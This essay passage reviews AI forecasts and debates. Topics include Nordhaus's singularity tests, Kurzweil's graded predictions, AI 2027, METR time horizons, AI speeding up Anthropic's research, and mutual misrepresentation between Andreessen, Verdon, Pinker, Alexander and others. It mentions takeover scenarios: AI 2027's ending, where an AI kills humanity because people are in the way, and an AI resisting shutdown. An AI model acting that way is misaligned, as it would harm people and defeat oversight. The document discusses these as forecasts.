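| Productivity growth is speeding up | No, it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital receives a growing share of income | Yes, but it would not reach 80%, where growth takes off in the model, until about 2100 |
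| Capital is growing faster than output | No |
| Computers, software and the like make up more of all capital | Yes, but a singularity would be over a century away |
| Statistics miss large gains from information technology, which show up in other industries | No |

The published article has seven tests. A reader in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* counted five as failed and said the other two put the singularity at least a century away. Another reader there accepted this as evidence against an early singularity, but still thought one might come soon.

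The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade (Fortune, 2026). He believes companies are starting to benefit from their investment in AI.

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives a reason to doubt that generative AI explains more than a small part of the improvement in productivity. Workers used it in only 5.7% of their working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If it made them 20% more productive in those hours, the increase in use would have raised overall productivity by about 0.3%.

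Economic growth was also far below Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year. Fortune reports that the American economy was on course to grow at an annual rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, which is fast for a rich country. Capital's share of income, one of the signs Nordhaus did find, had been rising by only about half a percentage point a year, and weaker unions or higher profits at a few large companies could also cause such a rise.

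The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows indicators based on Nordhaus's, with fixed rules for judging the strength of each sign. The lab's researchers warn that even positive readings would not prove that explosive growth is coming.

Negative results don't rule out every kind of singularity either. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model therefore leaves out machines that speed up innovation, which Good considered most important. If such a speedup began inside one company's laboratory, national statistics might not show it until very late.

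*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes two forecasts that differ in whether economic data can test them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that economic growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade, which can be checked against growth figures. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", an event that no one could foresee from economic statistics.

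### Forecasts that change the future

Even a forecast with a date and a measurement is hard to judge if making it changes the result. Land's circle at Warwick called such self-fulfilling fictions hyperstition. In a bank run, for example, customers hear a rumour that a healthy bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail.

Moore's law was partly a self-fulfilling forecast. Chip companies and their suppliers expected transistor counts to double on schedule, so they planned their research to meet that schedule. Their success shows that the doubling was possible, but not that it would have happened at the same pace without the prediction. Likewise, investors who pay for enormous data centres because they believe superintelligence is near may speed up its development.

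Verdon complains that obsessing over AI doom makes it more likely. He could be right if AI systems learn to imitate the murderous machines in stories about AI. Researchers could test this by training one model with such stories and another without them, then comparing their behavior.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If governments adopt Plan A and nobody dies, safety advocates will say that the precautions worked, and accelerationists will say that there was never any danger. If 2045 passed without a merger of people and machines, Kurzweil's supporters could blame regulation. Someone who believes in hyperstition can explain any failed prediction by saying that too few people believed it.

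Belief can't make every prediction come true, though. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold, often with generous patrons, and their methods never worked. If good ideas for improving AI run out quickly, enthusiasts can't make them easier to find by paying for more researchers.

A forecast is easier to prove wrong if it states its conditions. For example, a forecaster might say, "If companies keep doubling their spending on chips until 2029, and no government stops them, AI will be able to do any office job." Anyone can check the spending and the laws. If both conditions hold and AI still can't do the jobs, the forecaster was wrong and can't blame regulation or too little investment.

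## How the forecasts have turned out

Enough dated forecasts have come due to keep score. Kurzweil's record is the longest, and his score depends heavily on who does the marking.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described everyday life in 2009, 2019 and later. In January 2010 a blogger listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that the book contained 108, and graded them himself. *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (John Rennie, IEEE Spectrum, 2010) reports his grades: 89 "entirely correct", 13 due to come true within a few years, 3 partly correct, 2 about ten years off, and 1 wrong, which was a joke.

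Counting the first two groups as successes gives a success rate of 94.4%, which falls to 82% if the 13 late predictions don't count. Lateness matters by Kurzweil's own standard, because he says technology businesses often fail because of bad timing. In a longer analysis later that year, he counted 147 predictions and put his accuracy at 86%.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They rated fewer than half true or weakly true. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and volunteers judged more than half of them outright false.

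Loose wording explains much of the gap between Kurzweil's marks and the volunteers'. Rennie gives several examples from the 2009 list:

| Prediction for 2009 | Generous reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| People typically carry at least a dozen networked computers on their bodies | Phones, music players and bank cards with chips all count | Hardly anyone carried twelve, and most of those devices weren't networked |
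| Three-dimensional chips are common | Factories already made some | A 2008 survey expected them to reach only 6% of the market outside memory chips by 2015 |
| Glasses project images into the wearer's eyes | Such glasses existed | Almost nobody wore them |
| People commonly use software to translate phone calls | Apps appeared at the end of 2009 | An app that has just come out isn't in common use |

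A prediction can also be read so generously that it becomes trivial. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would "disappear" by 2010, which was literally false. He was right if he only meant that small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, but BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 are harder to defend. He expected life expectancy to exceed 100, but in the United States it was about 79. He also expected most roads to have automated driving systems and people to rarely use paper books. He was wrong even about computing power, the quantity that fits his law best. He predicted that a $4,000 machine would perform 20 million billion calculations per second, but a desktop computer costing over $10,000 performed about 11 trillion, nearly two thousand times fewer. Graphics chips doing less precise arithmetic would narrow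 the gap. His prediction that people would begin to have relationships with automated personalities, as companions and teachers, also seemed to have failed, but many people now have such relationships.

A forecaster with a low average score can still do well on the most important question. Kurzweil was badly wrong about cars, books and lifespans, but he also has a $20,000 bet with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor that an AI will pass as human by 2029. In 2010 neuroscientists and AI researchers called that timetable highly unrealistic, but few would call it that today.

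Yudkowsky's early dates, including his targets of 2005 and 2010 for the singularity, have all passed. In 2001 he expected his institute's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute never built such a system. He has mostly avoided naming dates since, so there is less to check.

### Sceptics and superforecasters

Sceptics have done badly at predicting what AI would be able to do. Alexander, who has collected Pinker's statements, says Pinker has doubted since 2019, when GPT-2 was new, that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was. In a 2022 debate, Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would manage it, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do it the following year.

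In February 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't tell that someone alive in the morning and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander, who chose these examples, is an opponent of Pinker's, and whether progress is exponential depends on how it is measured, as chess ratings show. But Pinker treated particular failures as signs of lasting limits, and those failures soon disappeared.

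Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In a 2022 tournament, a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. According to Williams, AI did so in July 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 points.

An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so a single surprise of this kind might be bad luck. Several misses in the same direction are harder to explain that way. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with results over 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that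 only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. When these executives predicted something within six months, it usually took six to eighteen.

| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open mathematical problem around 2054 | Median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who was more optimistic than most | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
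| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI can do three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |

Todd himself had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

The same few models produced all four of these results, so anyone who underestimated those models would be wrong on all four. The results show that progress in mathematics and programming was much faster than most people expected, but they provide little evidence about whether the same forecasters would be wrong about drug trials.

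### Grading "AI 2027"

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario of how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams thinks it has held up surprisingly well. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 with Kokotajlo as lead author, describes AI automating programming early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario contains many numbers, so Kokotajlo and his co-authors could check their predictions against what happened.

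In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast each quantity was moving relative to the AI 2027 scenario. A score of 1 means it was on schedule, and 0.5 means it was moving half as fast. The average score was about 0.65 in February 2026, and new data had raised it to about 0.75 by July.

The biggest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI repairs faults in real software. The scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than the predicted June. Its revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The revenue gap was much larger by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, compared with the $38 billion forecast for the leading AI company.

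The original graph of the length of tasks AI can do contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve but 1.04 times the pace of a typical curve from the model behind it. The lower figure is a fairer score for what readers saw in 2025, while the higher one is a better guide to whether the underlying reasoning worked.

A scenario can get the order of events right but the dates wrong. The events in *AI 2027* span 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 0.65 of the predicted pace, they would take about 51 months and end in mid-2029, and at 0.75 they would take 44 months and end around December 2028. These estimates assume a constant pace, but the scenario's central argument is that AI will start to speed up its own development. The best evidence on whether it will comes from METR.

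### How long a task can AI finish?

METR defines an AI's "time horizon" as the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the AI completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) found that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continues, the horizon will reach a working month, about 170 hours, around September 2027.

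Even people who expected fast progress have underestimated it. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours came out within weeks, and that her guess already looked much too cautious in March.

Progress in 2025 disappointed some optimists. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been good arguments for expecting very fast progress, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025. Instead, the horizon was doubling every 135 days, about 50% faster than the historical rate but with no great leap.

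The trend is more certain than the number of hours. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the data to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changes by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so the real figure behind "27 hours" might be 12 hours or 62.

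METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much real work. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The strongest challenge to the task-length forecasts comes from AI companies' internal data. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, measures how the company's researchers use AI agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to METR's 50% standard, so the horizon on OpenAI's real work is around three hours, roughly a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Results varied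 widely by task, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs the models.

The gap grows if the work has to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Extrapolating METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. OpenAI's own figure is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9, so the extrapolation is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

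Those ratios overstate the disagreement somewhat, because they compare the best model anywhere with the ones each company was using. When Naam matches the models, the ratio for OpenAI falls to 33. Some real research tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, at a doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold difference equals about a year and a half of progress. Anyone who uses METR's chart to predict when AI will replace researchers should allow for that delay, or explain why AI's performance on messy work will catch up faster.

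### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR has also tested the claim that the intelligence explosion depends on. A small team studied Anthropic from the inside for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining data on released and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's AI.

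The team tracked a combined score from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI now explained most of it.

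Anthropic's redactions make much of this hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the redacted evidence could help competitors, and adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A doubling would be more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.)

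1. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, improving methods three times as fast with the same computers takes about nine times as much work, because 3² = 9.
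3. The faster researchers use up the easy ideas, the more work each new one takes. Cotra therefore puts the necessary speed-up at around ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which fits. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and each step relies on a simple model of how research works. If better methods had accounted for most of the earlier progress, for example, the first step would require much less than a tripling.

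The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report:

| Date in 2026 | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April | Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces a company's programmers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | Forecasts get slightly shorter |
| November 10 | AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 |

The first row comes from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and the second from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

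They calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to, which puts this part of the story five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This figure is an estimate of how much AI helps researchers at one company. The finding that progress was running at 75% of the scenario's pace is based on an average of test scores, revenue and other results, so the two don't necessarily conflict. If both are right, the results should soon start to catch up.

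The November update also records a failed forecast. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. A model that was so wrong about the next three months is a weak basis for a date in 2027, though the miss is easy to remember as a success because it was in the direction singularitarians expect. To its credit, the group admits the miss and looks for its cause.

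### Medicine, the economy and catastrophe

Singularitarians' forecasts of what AI and other technology would do for people's lives have been much less accurate. Kurzweil's 1999 book includes a conversation with a fictional woman from the future, who tells him that new drugs have stopped most forms of cancer from being major killers. He replies that he wasn't willing to make that prediction. Rennie objects that this let Kurzweil both make the prediction and disown it. Cancer remains one of the main causes of death.

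Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also examine patients, advise surgeons and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption would lead one to expect failures of this sort.

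Cautious forecasters have been right about the economy so far. Todd and most others expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none. Nordhaus's tests also found no sign that a singularity was approaching. AI companies' revenue has exceeded forecasts, but at $65 billion a year it is only about 0.2% of the American economy. Kurzweil had expected uninterrupted American growth until 2019, but the 2008 recession interrupted it. The boldest predictions, such as a cure for most diseases or growth of 30% a year, aren't due yet.

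Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to score. In 2000 Yudkowsky warned that a war fought with nanotechnology might come before superintelligence, and no such war has happened. But anyone alive to check a forecast of extinction will find that humanity has survived, however great the danger was. Even with a 2% risk of extinction every year, which most people would consider terrifying, humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving ten years. A quiet decade is therefore weak evidence of safety, and we can infer little about this warning from the failure of earlier ones about other technologies.

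### The forecasters people remember

Thousands of people have made predictions about AI, so some were bound to look prescient by now, even if they were only guessing. If a thousand people each guess the results of five coin tosses, about 31 will get all five right by luck. If newspapers interview only those 31, readers will think that some people can foresee coin tosses.

People discuss Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario largely because it turned out well, so its accuracy may partly reflect luck. *AI 2027* is a better test of his skill because many readers already knew of his earlier success when it was published, so it wasn't singled out afterwards for being right. Its timeline has proved somewhat too fast, but it has been closer than most forecasts, which suggests that the first result wasn't just luck.

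A different selection of forecasts can give the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The other four were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. A reader of this list would conclude that enthusiasts exaggerate, but loud predictions tend to be extreme. Todd's list suggests that nearly everyone is too cautious, though it leans towards mathematics and programming, where AI did best.

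Tournaments avoid much of this trouble because the organisers write the questions in advance and record everyone's answers, including the unremarkable ones. A single correct forecast is much harder to interpret. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a prediction about AI and mathematics that Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy", and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Schmidt was right and Marcus was wrong, but judging which of them is the better forecaster would require a complete list of their other predictions.

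## Who has misrepresented whom

To settle a charge of misrepresentation, readers have to compare what someone said about an opponent with what the opponent wrote. Four disputes since 2023 left enough of a written record to do that.

### Andreessen and the machine that comes alive

Fortune's *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen* (2023) describes Andreessen's June 2023 essay as a 7,000-word manifesto against "doomers". Andreessen wrote in the essay that concern about AI risk had turned into a cult and that AI "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive".

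The people Marc Andreessen was answering don't claim that AI will come alive, as he implied when he said it was no more likely to do so than a toaster. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that an AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but could use the atoms in your body for something else. Chalmers judged intelligence only by behaviour, to avoid having to decide whether a machine has a mind. A missile isn't alive either, but one with a faulty guidance system can still chase the wrong target.

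In his June 13 reply, *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, Dwarkesh Patel called it "obviously false" that people will completely control any system they build, and thought a programmer like Andreessen should know better. He pointed out that the engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear power station didn't want it to melt down. This is a good argument against the idea that a machine without wishes must be under control. But a reactor doesn't resist attempts to shut it down, so Andreessen could accept the example and still doubt that an AI would resist them.

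Some readers thought Patel had been unfair in turn. He wrote of something "potentially more powerful than any human", and one reader objected that Andreessen had only said AI would augment human intelligence. Another replied that such power followed from everything Andreessen expected AI to do. It may follow, but people can also achieve great things with a tool that has no power of its own. Patel was drawing a conclusion from Andreessen's view rather than reporting it.

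Patel also complained that Andreessen confused people who fear losing control of AI with people who want to police what chatbots say. Andreessen used "thought police" to mean the second group, although the Fortune headline mentions them in the same sentence as the doomers. The two groups are often at odds. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's present effects on society and those most concerned about its future dangers. The March 2023 pause letter, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, made that conflict public.

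So the belief in living machines is a straw man. The word "cult" is harder to judge, because it describes how people behave rather than what they claim. One of Patel's readers noted that even if everyone who feared AI belonged to a cult, Andreessen would still have to show that AI won't kill people.

Andreessen's critics have misreported him too. In *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, Marcus wrote that Andreessen's October 2023 manifesto declares anyone who disagrees "to be both immoral and an Enemy". Andreessen does list enemies in the manifesto, but he describes them as bad ideas, not bad people. Marcus's reading is partly understandable, because Andreessen also calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder, an accusation that seems aimed at people rather than ideas. Marcus's complaint that Andreessen named 56 allies and nobody who disagreed was better founded.

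By April 2026 Andreessen was making a criticism that fits his opponents better, since many safety advocates do expect very fast change. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argues that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast. His reason is that eight billion people are messy and slow to adapt.

### Does e/acc want humans dead?

In December 2023, just after Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote a post about Verdon's beliefs. He condemned Forbes for publishing the name. In a heading, he also stated as fact that Verdon was advocating actions "He Thinks Would Probably Kill Everyone", and he wrote that Verdon thought this would be good. Mowshowitz was confident that Verdon would accept the description.

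That description combines two claims: that Verdon would be content with a future that belonged to machines, and that he expects fast AI development to kill people and wants it anyway.

Commenters answered with passages from Verdon and Bayeslord's 2022 text, which support the first claim fairly well. Verdon and Bayeslord disclaim any allegiance to biology and write that working directly on moving intelligence out of it is one of the best ways to help civilisation grow. But they don't write that this will probably kill everyone. One commenter passed on a friend's explanation that Verdon trusts markets to keep AI friendly. On that view, a market wouldn't produce an AI that exterminated its customers, because killing them would destroy an enormous amount of value. Supporters of e/acc would be glad if some conscious machines survived an asteroid that wiped out humanity, but that is different from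 causing the extinction themselves.

Yudkowsky had said that he and Verdon didn't seem to disagree about which actions lead to which outcomes, only about whether the outcome was terrible. If the friend was right, Yudkowsky was mistaken, because the two men disagree about a fact. Another commenter largely endorsed a prediction that AIs built on almost any principles would care about other minds and wouldn't enslave anyone. The prediction came with a promise to back off if it proved wrong. Someone who holds that view may be badly mistaken about AI, but doesn't want anyone to die.

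Verdon did little to clear this up. By Mowshowitz's account, he turned down a debate with Patel, whom he accused of promoting dubious cryptocurrencies, and had already withdrawn from one with Dan Hendrycks. A commenter blamed his irony and "technobabble" for the many ways people could read him. In the 2026 Manifold interview, Verdon called living, thinking matter precious, which fits the milder reading but leaves open whether that matter has to be human.

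Mowshowitz was more careful about the rest of the movement. He wrote that perhaps 15% of e/acc supporters held this position, according to surveys, and that most held more reasonable views. He also objected to the word "decel". He wrote that he and Yudkowsky support nuclear power and most other technologies, and that the investor Vinod Khosla had argued as if they didn't.

Verdon's own words therefore support the charge that he would accept non-human heirs, but not the charge that he expects his programme to kill everyone. A writer who attributes that expectation to a named person needs to quote that person stating it.

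### Nine people in a Twitter poll

In 2024 Kat Woods, an AI safety advocate, ran a Twitter poll and later wrote that about one in three effective accelerationists (e/acc) would be fine with all humans dying and AI becoming the dominant species. Only about 33 of the poll's 253 responses came from people who said they were e/acc, and about nine of those 33 gave that answer.

Nine out of 33 is 27%, which is nearer to one in four. The margin of error for a random sample is roughly

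1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

where p is the share and n is the number of people. With p at 0.27 and n at 33, this comes to about 15 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 42%. To bring the margin down to 5 points, Woods would have needed around 300 e/acc supporters.

The 15% figure Mowshowitz had mentioned falls just inside that range. If 15% of supporters held the view, about one in twenty random groups of 33 supporters would include nine or more who held it.

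The formula accounts only for random sampling error, and the sample wasn't random. People saw the poll because they followed Woods or someone who shared it. Nobody checked whether those who ticked "e/acc" meant it, which matters because people in the movement enjoy provoking safety advocates. If four of the nine were joking, the share among the other 29 would be 17%.

An effective altruist who shared Woods's worries about AI pointed most of this out. This critic described the answer as being OK with AIs replacing humans, which is weaker than being OK with everyone dying, since people could also be replaced by having no more children. But the critic went too far in dismissing nine responses as meaningless. If the answers were honest, they show that some supporters hold the view and that most of those who answered don't. "About one in three" was an unfair summary because it made a rough guess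 look like a measurement.

### Pinker and Alexander

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on X to a public debate. He told Pinker, "I think you've done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous." In another post he wrote that Pinker's main contributions to public discussion had been personal attacks, some of them repeated from other people. According to these attacks, people who fear AI do so only because they are male, can't be trusted because they live "unconventional lifestyles", and should be laughed out of the room.

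In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate. He thought debates in front of a voting audience reward clever insults more than accuracy. He had taken part in only one, and an opponent, Malcolm Gladwell, had opened it by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most disaster scenarios, beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He wrote that he had never called Alexander names or even publicly disagreed with him.

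Alexander replied on October 6. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's writing on AI had been "dishonorable". Since California law forbade a duel, he wanted to read Pinker's words aloud to him on a stage and watch him squirm.

Alexander exaggerated in September when he complained that Pinker's main contribution was insults. He spends a good part of his own letter answering four of Pinker's arguments about AI, and he recalls a 2022 debate on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog in which Pinker argued about the nature of intelligence.

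The same debate makes it hard to accept that Pinker had never publicly disagreed with Alexander. By Alexander's account, the two made opposite guesses about whether larger models would stop making simple mistakes. Pinker's distinction between ideas and people also leaves out attacks on groups. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a comment in which he wrote that people who discuss the threat from AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He said those communities had "jumped the shark" when they moved on from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with uploaded minds. Pinker hadn't named Alexander, but Alexander is one of the best-known writers in both communities and had good reason to think the remark included him.

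An older complaint against Pinker is that he misrepresents his sources and opponents. Before turning against longtermism, Émile Torres traced quotations in the chapter on existential threats in Pinker's 2018 book and found that some were taken out of context. Another reader, who otherwise admires Pinker, said that Pinker keeps asking why an AI would have the goal of killing everyone. Safety advocates mostly worry about an AI that kills people because they are in the way of some other goal.

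Pinker's long reply of November 23 partly answers that objection. It opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because humans have become "too much of an impediment". Pinker correctly identifies the passage as the scenario's "race" ending, and he gives Alexander's odds of human extinction from AI as one in five to one in three.

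Straight after those odds, Pinker writes that Alexander has given no dates but that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the most likely year according to the scenario's authors. A reader would take this to mean the most likely year for extinction. In *AI 2027*, however, 2027 is when AI reaches superintelligence, and the killing in Pinker's opening quotation happens in mid-2030. He adds that the authors' median dates were somewhat later, but the sentence still makes the forecast look as though events were about to refute it, when the predicted extinction was more than three years away.

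By then the two sides had more in common than their tone suggested. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) notes that Alexander and Pinker both think AI is dangerous and would regulate it but not ban it. Robbins also highlights Pinker's description of Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". The phrase is rude but makes a serious point, since there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a percentage.

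Alexander was right that Pinker had belittled a group Alexander belongs to, and Pinker was right that Alexander had ignored his arguments in September, but both were wrong about their own conduct.

Alexander had faced a similar complaint before. In March 2023 he accused the economist Tyler Cowen of reasoning that, because nobody can predict what AI will do, it will be fine. Cowen called this "a gross misrepresentation" in Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI development will go ahead whatever anyone thinks, as well as his argument about China. The omission was unfair because Cowen's case for going ahead depended on what would happen if America didn't.

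### Following the money

People on both sides also make claims about their opponents' motives. In September 2026, after a widely shared resignation, many accounts on X accused people who warn about AI of running a paid campaign for left-wing causes or for OpenAI and Anthropic. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replies that industry insiders and political groups were spreading this story and have their own reasons to want AI unregulated. Johnston accepts that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

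Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of the accusation: that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get rules that keep out smaller rivals. He calls all three "clearly false" and notes that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

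The survey is good evidence that the worry didn't start as a sales pitch, even if worried researchers were more likely to fill it in. But it provides little evidence about what companies do with the worry once it exists. A chief executive can both sincerely believe in the danger and profit from the worry, making him both a "Baptist" and a "bootlegger" in Andreessen's comparison with Prohibition. Johnston's evidence has the same limit, since knowing who paid to spread an argument is a reason to check it but doesn't show that it is wrong.

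### Why the charge keeps coming back

Katja Grace, who led that survey, asked in June 2026 whether e/acc really existed. Much of her answer explains why its opponents struggle to describe it fairly.

Grace thought e/acc seemed to combine two incompatible views. One is that AI will be incredibly powerful and ought to replace people because it is better than they are. The other is that AI is unimpressive and slow, and therefore safe. The three or so supporters she had spoken to each held unusual views, so any criticism of "what e/acc believes" will misrepresent some supporters. She added that safety advocates are no more uniform, since some want AI development to stop and others seem to want Anthropic to take over the world.

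The replies supported what she had said. One person divided supporters into followers of Nick Land who think humans deserve to be replaced, posters who write "ACCELERATE AT ALL COSTS" because it spreads better than what they believe, and people who mainly fear that regulation will concentrate power. Another person, who was "pro-AI" but didn't use the label, couldn't rule out catastrophe but opposed technology bans on principle. Proving that AI is dangerous would not address that objection.

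One commenter's steelman of e/acc is that its supporters think AI is unlikely to go rogue, but quite likely to become a permanent tool of their political opponents if those opponents regulate it. They would therefore accept doubling the first risk to halve the second. This trade would cut the total risk from 41% to 22% for someone who puts the two risks at 1% and 40%, but raise it from 30% to 45% for someone who puts them at 20% and 10%. These totals treat both outcomes as equally bad, which few safety advocates would accept. People can disagree about the trade because they estimate the risks differently, without either side being callous or stupid.

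Jokes make the problem worse. When critics took e/acc's slogans literally in 2023, the writer Mike Solana replied that it wasn't a movement, "just a funny, technologically progressive meme". Mowshowitz answered that memes don't write manifestos or declare people enemies. Both descriptions fit some of the posts. Someone who posts "accelerate or die" to thousands of strangers can't fairly complain if some of them believe it. Critics still shouldn't quote a line as a plan when they know it is a joke.

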